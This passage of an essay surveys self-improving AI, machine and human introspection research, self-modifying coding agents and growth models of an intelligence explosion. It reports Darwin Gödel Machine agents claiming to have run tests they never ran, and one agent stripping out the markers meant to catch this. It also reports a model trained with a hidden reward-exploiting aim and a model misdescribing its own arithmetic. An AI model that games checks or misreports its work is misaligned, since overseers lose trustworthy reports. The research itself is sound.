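A designer can also demand proof of something narrower about each change, without trying to prove that its successor's general reasoning is sound. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a system that can rewrite the rules by which it runs programs, but only if each change comes with a proof in Lean that existing programs will still work as before. A small, trusted checker tests the proof. In one example, the checker accepted a rule that turned the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) into a multiplication, with the answer 24, while (+ 1 2) still gave 3. It rejected a rule that would have doubled every numerical result. Amin suggests that language models could write both the changes and the proofs.

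Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here, because the checker doesn't have to prove itself sound. But somebody has to state the required property precisely, which is easy for "existing programs give the same results" but not for "better at research". Somebody also has to trust the checker. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that adding more AI overseers only shifts this problem to the overseers, because one weaker than the system it checks will have blind spots, and one just as powerful needs checking too. This is a worst-case result about systems that can modify themselves in any way, so it applies less to a short, unchanging checker that people can read in full.

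Tests are the usual substitute for proof, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 uses them in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test, and Moser and colleagues show that adding randomness to the test doesn't help. But if the test has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, a program can try every candidate and find one that beats the current version on that test, if there is one. A candidate designed to run the whole test on itself and then do the opposite of the predicted result runs out of time.

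The remaining danger is that the timed test measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises at every step while true performance falls. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
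| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one task faster and ruins another that was too slow for the test to count. No system in the series tries to deceive the test. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

### Building a successor without vouching for it

Löb's theorem supports the claim that no system can prove its successor sound, but only for successors that reason at least as powerfully as their designer. It does not show that no system can build a successor better than itself. Moser and colleagues say that their results do not rule out self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same view and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

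The plant's agent is stuck because its rule forbids any action without proof. People don't follow such a rule. Nobody proved Deep Blue sound before it played Kasparov, and AI laboratories release each new model based on tests. A designer that doesn't require proof can build a more capable successor, but it may also build a faulty one, which may be worse at noticing faults in the successor it designs.

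A program that searches for proofs in T can easily write a successor that proves more than it can, by adding the axiom that T is consistent. If T is sound, the successor proves everything the original could, as well as the consistency of T, which the original could never prove. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding an axiom like this also makes the proofs of some old theorems enormously shorter. The successor can write its own successor in the same way. If T is sound, every program in the series is sound, although none of them can prove its own soundness.

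## How much people and AI models know of their own workings

The proofs about self-knowledge set limits for ideal reasoners, but people and AI models know much less about themselves than those limits allow. Psychologists began measuring this shortfall in people decades ago, and researchers now run similar tests on language models. A correct answer about oneself doesn't prove self-knowledge, because an outsider might have guessed it too. The better tests therefore measure whether people or models know more about themselves than a well-informed observer does.

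### People's reasons for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean–moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the share of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, for example that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

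In an older experiment, from 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless one.

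Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by asking what could plausibly have caused it. In one of their studies, students read an extract from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional effect. Yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the effect, and those who had not read it predicted much the same.

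Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, so these experiments don't show that people usually are. Some of the answers may also have been partly true. A shopper who said that the last pair of stockings seemed better made may really have had that impression, without knowing that the pair's position had caused it.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% when counting those they reported only afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained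 the choice they had not made as confidently, and in as much detail, as their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness". The experiment shows that people can sincerely invent reasons, though they have little cause to remember why they preferred one stranger's face to another.

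People describe their own thinking much more accurately when they weigh up options deliberately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or traffic noise. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had predicted 0.44.

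Morris and colleagues also paid observers to estimate a chooser's weights after seeing all of that person's choices. For homes, the choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. People therefore seem to have some inside knowledge of how they choose. But fewer than half of the choosers correctly identified the whole method they had used to combine the attributes, even though the researchers had told them beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing.

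### The worm with 302 neurons

Nobody can observe their own neurons by introspection, and studying neurons from outside is also hard. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Yet the exact relationship between this wiring, the worm's neural activity and its behaviour "remains unresolved", according to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026). Biologists have some idea how the worm's sensory neurons respond and how its motor neurons control muscles. They know relatively little about how the neurons in between produce the worm's decisions (*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*).

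A wiring map leaves out much of what neurons do. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons one at a time in the heads of 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons and compared the results with predictions from the wiring. The predictions were less accurate than assuming an average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength of each connection to fit the data improved the predictions, but they were still poor. Some signals passed between neurons with no direct connection, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells.

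A human brain has almost 300 million times as many neurons as the worm, so Hayek's worry that a mind can't explain anything as complex as itself can't be why biologists haven't fully explained the worm. They seem to lack measurements more than brainpower.

Larger maps have come quickly. A 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain covered about 140,000 neurons. In June 2026, an international team published the first map that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system followed in September. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to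 date. The researchers plan to map small fish next. A mouse has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person about 850,000 times as many, according to Kyllmann and Keesey's *Connectomes* (2026).

Kyllmann and Keesey consider these maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding a brain, because a map shows one animal's wiring at one moment but not how strongly each connection works. Even so, incomplete maps have led to discoveries. The fly map showed that two types of neuron in the visual system have mirror-image connections, which suggested that together they act as a switch between two streams of information about fly-sized objects. The map also linked this switch to neurons involved in aggression, and experiments confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on the switch.

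### Whether a model can predict itself

A language model's developer can record every number in it, so nothing in the model is hidden the way the worm's drifting chemicals are. But a model doesn't normally use those records when it answers a question about itself. It produces the answer the same way it produces any other text, so the answer may just repeat what people have written about language models.

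*Looking Inward* (Felix Binder and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same record of that behaviour. The models predicted features of an answer, such as its second letter or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 48% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same data about Llama, was correct about 32% of the time. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed too. But the method failed on more complex tasks, and a model may be able to predict a short answer just by working out most of it internally.

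A model could also win this contest without any inside knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Siyuan Song and colleagues, points out that two models differ in their training data and in how they learn, so one may be better suited to predicting answers like its own. Song and colleagues compared nearly identical models instead. They asked 21 models which sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, and checked the replies against the probabilities the models gave those sentences and words. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

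Models did better in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which used much the same method as Morris and colleagues' study of people. The researchers trained models to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated weights, then asked them what weights they were using. The models had never seen the weights written down, but they reported them fairly accurately and became more accurate with practice.

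### Noticing a planted concept

In late 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published a different test, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers first find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, by comparing the model's activity on that concept with its activity on others. They then tell the model that somebody may have planted a "thought" in it, add the pattern to its activity on some trials, and ask whether it notices anything. The model can't learn the answer from the text it reads, which is the same whether or not they have added the pattern.

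Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the planted concept on about 20% of trials, and less sophisticated models did much worse, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. Uzay Macar and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that the two models almost never claimed to notice a concept when none had been planted. If researchers planted a concept in half of the trials, a "yes" from either model would almost certainly be right, but after a "no" there would still be a 44% chance that they had planted one. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the other things it said about the experience.

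Several groups repeated the test in 2026. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the freely downloadable Qwen-32B and in two larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald tested 821 concepts on a Qwen model and a Llama model. The two models raised no false alarms in a total of 80 control trials. They often detected that something had happened but frequently named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. Macar and colleagues found that models detect planted concepts best after the training that turns them into assistants. Another group trained a Qwen model for the task and reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms, which suggests that training could make this kind of self-report fairly reliable.

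It's less clear that noticing a planted concept is self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect the change but asks whether they represent their own internal state or merely react to something irregular. A reader can notice a garbled sentence without observing their own mind, and a model might do something similar. As evidence for this view, *Latent Introspection* describes models that passed the test but could not reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a matching change to the text.

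To measure how hard the task is, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had the model OLMo 3 32B read nine short sentences while they altered its internal processing of one of them, then asked it which one they had altered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it six layers later. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's internal activity. It was right 99.1% of the time on the trained model and 37.2% on an untrained version of the network, whose weights were still random.

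The planted changes were four times as large as the model's normal activity, and their traces are evidently easy to find even in a network that has learned nothing. A model that reports such a trace may have no access to subtler parts of its processing. Rubin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Emilio Ferrara in which simple classifiers could identify changes from a model's activity even when the model's own reports were unreliable.

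### Adding one way and explaining another

In March 2025 Anthropic published a clear case of a model giving a false account of its own method. Researchers had developed "circuit tracing", which replaces parts of a model with a more readable approximation and traces how the active features influence one another as the model produces an answer. They check these traces by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as expected.

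Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

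The model probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately, by getting better at predicting answers. Nobody had taught it to describe the method it developed. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people give the explanation that seems most plausible. An observer who knew only the question and the answer could reasonably have guessed the schoolbook method. But researchers could check the model's internal activity on that sum, which Maier could not do with his subjects.

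### Models that explain other models

Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers have therefore tried giving the work to AI models, an approach called automated interpretability.

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron responded to each word and wrote a short explanation, such as "references to films". It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's responses to other text. A score of 1 meant the predictions followed the real responses perfectly. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher.

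Even an explanation with a high score can be wrong. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the explanations OpenAI was most confident in. The neurons often responded to text that the explanation did not cover, or failed to respond to text that it did. Changing the neurons also had little or no effect on the behaviour that the explanations implied. Neurons are hard to explain partly because one neuron is often involved in several unrelated things. Researchers have since developed ways to split a model's activity into "features" that are easier to name, and circuit tracing depends on these features.

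A more practical test is whether an AI system can find out something important about another model. In 2025 Anthropic built agents based on Claude and had them investigate a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The aim was to get high scores from the programs that rate AI answers, even by exploiting their faults. An agent working alone, with tools for reading the model's internal features, found the aim in 13% of its investigations. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

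Models also seem to have some advantage in explaining their own workings. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features represent and which parts of a text influenced their answers. A model generally explained its own workings better than another model could, even a much more capable one. This is better evidence of inside knowledge than the planted concepts, because the questions were about the model's ordinary processing. A copy of the model should have the same advantage in explaining it, because the copy has exactly the same features.

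### Pausing, editing and rerunning

Experiments on software can answer questions that experiments on people can't. In Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment, about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. Nobody can tell which half, because a student who has learned "ocean–moon" can't answer again without having learned it. With a language model, however, a researcher can restore its earlier state, remove the word pair, repeat the same random choices and see whether the answer changes.

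Rubin and colleagues used this freedom to give the same test to versions of their model saved at different stages of training. Psychologists can't retest a child at an earlier age to find out when an ability appeared. After training on 8.4 billion words or word pieces, the model was still guessing, though the classifier could already find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. The model learned to report the change only later.

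Being able to repeat an experiment exactly also helps a great deal. In Randi and colleagues' worms, the same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition. Software is much more consistent, but some of Rubin and colleagues' repeat runs did not quite reproduce the saved activity, because the results depended on which version of a standard calculation the computer used.

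Even with a complete record of a model's activity, researchers still have to work out what it means. The main stream of activity in OLMo 3 32B has 64 layers with 5,120 numbers each, or 327,680 numbers for every piece of text the model reads. Researchers can change parts one at a time to see what each does alone, but parts also work in combination, and 300 parts that can each be on or off have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings. Thomas McGrath and colleagues also found in 2023 that when they disabled one layer of a language model, a later layer often partly made up for the loss, so the damage was smaller than the layer's normal contribution.

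## Building a better mind without understanding one's own

Developers know little about how their best language models work inside, yet the models keep getting better, which suggests that a designer doesn't have to understand a mind to improve it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, however, argued that nobody can design a system more intelligent than people without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution can reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one, so their users don't need to know how people think. There are other reasons to doubt that a mind can build a better one, and some don't depend on self-knowledge.

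### Chiang, Chollet and Hall

In the 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Ted Chiang asked why anyone should expect a person with an IQ of 300 to be able to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350. Many people have an IQ of 130 and a few have 160, but none of them has found out how to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. Chiang also doubted that minds have "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding the whole system. He didn't think speed would be enough either, because running a program as capable as an average programmer for a year at a hundred times normal speed would be like locking that programmer in a room for a century with a single task.

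One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces faster instructions than the old one. Using the new compiler to translate its own code makes it run faster too. But doing this again produces the same program, because recompiling doesn't change how the compiler translates code.

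*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* replies that going from 300 to 301 sounds much easier than going from 300 to 350, and that fifty such steps would cover the distance. This is not a strong reply, since small steps add up only if there is always another one to take, and the compiler has only one. The essay argues more convincingly that people can't attach a second brain to their own, but developers have made language models far more capable by using more compute, without understanding the networks that result. AI can therefore be improved in at least one way that isn't possible for the brains Chiang uses as evidence, which nobody can enlarge, copy or edit.

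François Chollet objected in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He argued that no individual can build an AI as intelligent as a person, though civilisation may manage it over a long time. He saw no reason why the resulting AI should do better alone than one person can. He added that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

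Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and this did not stop people from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. He agreed that any mind needs some experience of the world, but said this doesn't mean it needs a lot. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks exist, but he thought they would slow progress without stopping it. He suggested that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, progress might be only fifty times as fast.

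AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can sometimes do without an inherited culture. It could learn from about five million games without anyone's help because the rules of Go determine who has won. Physics and medicine have no equivalent rules for determining whether an answer is right. AlphaGo Zero also became better at Go without becoming better at designing Go programs, which people at DeepMind still had to do. Chollet's argument gives a reason to expect slower progress wherever an AI system has to wait for results from the outside world, though it doesn't establish a limit to that progress.

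The third objection is that earlier AI programs meant to keep learning stopped making progress. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that such programs "run out of steam" so regularly that many researchers called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". The best-known cases are two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. The first, AM, produced mathematical concepts in the 1970s by altering short pieces of code that defined older concepts, and it rediscovered the prime numbers this way. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that AM stalled because its definitions got longer. A small change to a short definition often gave another meaningful definition, but most changes to longer ones gave nonsense. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also alter its own rules for deciding what to try, but it stalled too.

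Hall pointed out that by this reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Evolution also makes small changes to a growing structure, so genes must describe bodies in a way that keeps small changes useful even when the body is complicated. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, and was most convinced by the example of the scientific community, which keeps finding new ways to learn. Hall thought an AI with an IQ of 100, however fast, might just get a lot of work done, and that a takeoff would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. This is a guess, but an interesting one, because it requires both good minds and many of them. He was wrong to expect that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers but not programmers, since programming was one of the first things language models did well.

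### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

All three objections raise the question of how much a gain in intelligence improves a mind's ability to design other minds. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out the optimistic answer, the proportionality thesis, which is that design ability rises in step with intelligence. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. The fiftieth machine would be about 117 times as intelligent as people, on whatever scale makes such a comparison meaningful.

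Chalmers described three ways this could go wrong. Intelligence might have an upper limit that people are already close to. People might not be intelligent enough to start the series. Or the returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Like Walsh's halving series, this one would level off, at about 21% above human intelligence.

He found the first possibility unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum. He took diminishing returns more seriously, but argued that small differences between designers often make a large difference to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who differed only modestly from an average person but helped create the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. The example is suggestive but doesn't settle much, because a computer is not a more intelligent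 mind than Turing's, and Turing relied on other people's mathematics and engineering.

Whether the thesis holds also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers noted that if it holds on one measure, it will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore showed that the argument can work without a general measure of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps its owner create systems with more of that ability. Programming ability would then keep growing, but it would still be unclear which other abilities would grow with it. For example, a system could become a superb programmer without getting much better at making peace.

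When Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the whole argument depended on it. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. If a "superteacher" is better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including teaching teachers, then superteachers should produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Nobody expects this. Good teaching helps, and an extra year of school seems to raise IQ scores by a few points, but each generation of pupils starts with the same kind of brain. AI designers can change the learner as well as the lessons, so the parody doesn't refute Good's argument, but it does show that the argument needs evidence about returns.

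### Evolution and gradient descent as designers

Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything. Copying mistakes create variants of genes, and variants that help their carriers leave more descendants become more common. If a variant gives its carriers 1% more children than everyone else, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation. The variant then takes about 920 generations, or roughly 23,000 years in humans, to go from 1% of the population to 99%. Most useful variants die out before then. A new one with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of becoming common, because its first few carriers may have no children for unrelated reasons.

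Chalmers argued that if evolution can produce human intelligence without forethought, people should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that we may owe our existence to extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still look back at a history in which evolution had succeeded. Chalmers accepted that this weakened his argument.

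Training neural networks is better evidence, because developers have done it many times. The standard method, gradient descent, adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors.

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The cat sat on the", and the next word in the training text is "mat". To keep the example small, suppose the model scores only two words, giving "mat" 0 and "moon" 1.4.

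1. The model turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This gives *e*⁰ = 1 for "mat" and *e*^1.4 ≈ 4 for "moon", so the probabilities are about 20% and 80%.
2. The procedure works out how the error would change if each score went up slightly. With the usual measure of error, this slope is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is correct. It is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "mat" and 0.8 for "moon". Raising the score for "mat" would therefore reduce the error, and raising the score for "moon" would increase it.
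3. The procedure moves each score against its slope by a small multiple, here 0.5. The score for "mat" goes up by 0.4, to 0.4, and the score for "moon" goes down by 0.4, to 1.0.
4. With the new scores, the probability of "mat" is about 35%.

In a real model, the scores come from a long calculation involving billions of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers instead of the scores. The procedure works backwards through the calculation, layer by layer, to find the slope for every number. It then changes all the numbers slightly and repeats the process with more text. After trillions of words, the model can write programs and prove theorems, even though no step required anyone to know what any of the numbers does.

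Gradient descent is less blind than evolution. Natural selection depends on how well a whole animal does, which is weak evidence about any one gene. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every number in the network by working backwards through it, which takes only about twice as much computation as making the prediction. Testing a billion numbers one at a time would take a billion extra predictions. Chalmers's other worry is that a search may get stuck on a low peak with higher ones out of reach. This also seems less serious with so many numbers to adjust, because at least one direction usually leads upwards.

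Both processes are counterexamples to the claim that building a mind requires understanding one, but they don't show that a mind can build one alone. People still choose the network's layout, the training text and the measure of error, and they write the code that runs the training. Since 2025, AI systems have also been searching for improvements to that kind of code.

### Programs that improve AI code

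*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that began with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive. The agent looked through records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposed a new feature for itself and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. When picking agents to modify, the system chose high scorers more often.

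After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary. For example, agents learned to replace a few lines instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a language model pick the best. That last change is best-of-*N*, so part of the gain came from extra attempts.

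Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. The early gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better than the original at improving agents. In another version, the system kept only the latest agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. Keeping old agents helped because the path to the best agent included two steps at which the score fell.

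The language model inside the agents never changed, and Zhang and colleagues say that this limits what the system can achieve. The tools the system found did work with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, scored 19.0% with the original tools and 59.5% with the improved ones. But in the same month, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Opus 4 scored about 72% on SWE-bench using only tools for running commands and replacing text in files. A better model with simple tools therefore outscored the old model after two weeks of self-improvement, although the two tests did not use exactly the same bugs.

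Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, examine when such improvement has to level off. Gains on a score capped at 100% must eventually shrink. They argue that gains will shrink as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, but that an agent may be able to enlarge this set by rewriting the software around its model. For example, an agent might write a testing script and use it in later rounds to check repairs it couldn't have checked before. They assume that a fixed model still sets a final limit on improvement.

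Their own data don't show whether this explanation is right. They gave agents based on Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero, but the bugs left over were also the harder ones. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next, but it also fell in sessions from before programmers had AI tools.

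Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, works on algorithms instead of on its own code. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%. Since Gemini models proposed the changes, AI was improving its own development, but a 1% gain is far too small to make that improvement self-sustaining.

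In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies the same idea to the code that trains a small language model. An agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts new text better. In about two days, Karpathy's agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, so it was impressive that the agent found improvements he had missed. But the agent mostly corrected settings and small oversights, and did not come up with a new kind of model.

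Some newer systems also try to improve the search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) states that the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents, whereas Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do as well as by its own score. This directly addresses the doubt Walsh raised, because an agent that is good at fixing bugs may be poor at producing better agents.

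### What search costs

Search needs many trials. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion pieces of text, more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of thirteen. About 34 of every 35 changes Karpathy's agent tried were no use. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), a coding agent spent 123 rounds over several weeks trying to improve a simulated robot's ability to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. When each trial is a long training run, the resources that trials require can hold back AI progress as a whole.

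Two recent systems save time by replacing some of the tests with a model's judgment. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) identifies testing each change as the step that uses the most resources, and has a language model compare changes in pairs instead. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) doesn't use task scores at all to decide which changes to keep. Its agents try different modifications, read the resulting code and combine the parts that fit together. Both methods depend on a model's understanding of code, so they are no longer blind search. However, a model may consistently choose changes that look good but don't help, and without scores this would take a long time to discover.

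A search also improves whatever its designers measure, even if they wanted something else. Lenat found that one of Eurisko's rules had risen in value by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem 40 years later. Its agents sometimes reported running tests that they had not run, and when Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce these false reports, one agent raised its score by removing the markers used to detect them. The more changes a system tries, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the measure. A search would keep a change that exploited such a flaw, though a designer who understood why the change had raised the score could reject it.

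The hardest drawback of a blind search to measure is what it never finds. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution never gave animals wheels or steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads there, but human engineers use both wheels and steel. A blind search struggles to find changes that help only in combination, just as a team struggles to use facts that mean nothing until one member knows them all. An engineer who knows why the changes belong together can make them all at once, which Chalmers called "hill-leaping", in contrast to climbing step by step.

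Language models can skip some trial and error because they were trained on engineers' explanations of why things work. This is probably why agents find useful changes in hundreds of tries rather than billions. The advantage should be smaller for ideas that nobody has written about yet.

Even a crude explanation can save a lot of searching. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 small and medium-sized language models and fitted a formula for how a model's error depends on its size and the amount of text it learns from. The formula implied that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind then trained a model called Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size of its earlier model Gopher and learned from more than four times as much text. Chinchilla took about the same amount of compute to train and did better on nearly every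 test. The formula let the researchers design a better model without knowing what any of its 70 billion parameters did. Trial and error with full-sized models would not have worked, because each trial would have cost millions of dollars.

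## How more and better researchers enter forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what happens once AI systems do AI research usually start from a model that economists built for human research. It uses one number for how much extra researchers speed up progress and another for how quickly improvements get harder to find. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about the values of these two numbers and whether they will stay the same when the researchers are programs.

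### The growth equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a laboratory can get from a fixed amount of compute, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the percentage by which *A* grows each year is proportional to

*L*^λ · *A*^(−β).

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the two exponents. The parallelism exponent λ describes "stepping on toes". At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. β describes "fishing out", where improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. If β is 0.4, software that is a thousand times as good is 16 times as hard to improve by another 1%.

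Suppose a laboratory suddenly has a thousand times as much research labour. It makes progress about 63 times as fast if λ is 0.6 (1,000^0.6), but only about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4. If labour then stays constant, this gain fades as further software improvements get harder to find.

If AI systems do all the research, though, labour keeps increasing. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives *A*^λ · *A*^(−β), or *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Forecasters usually write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the returns parameter.

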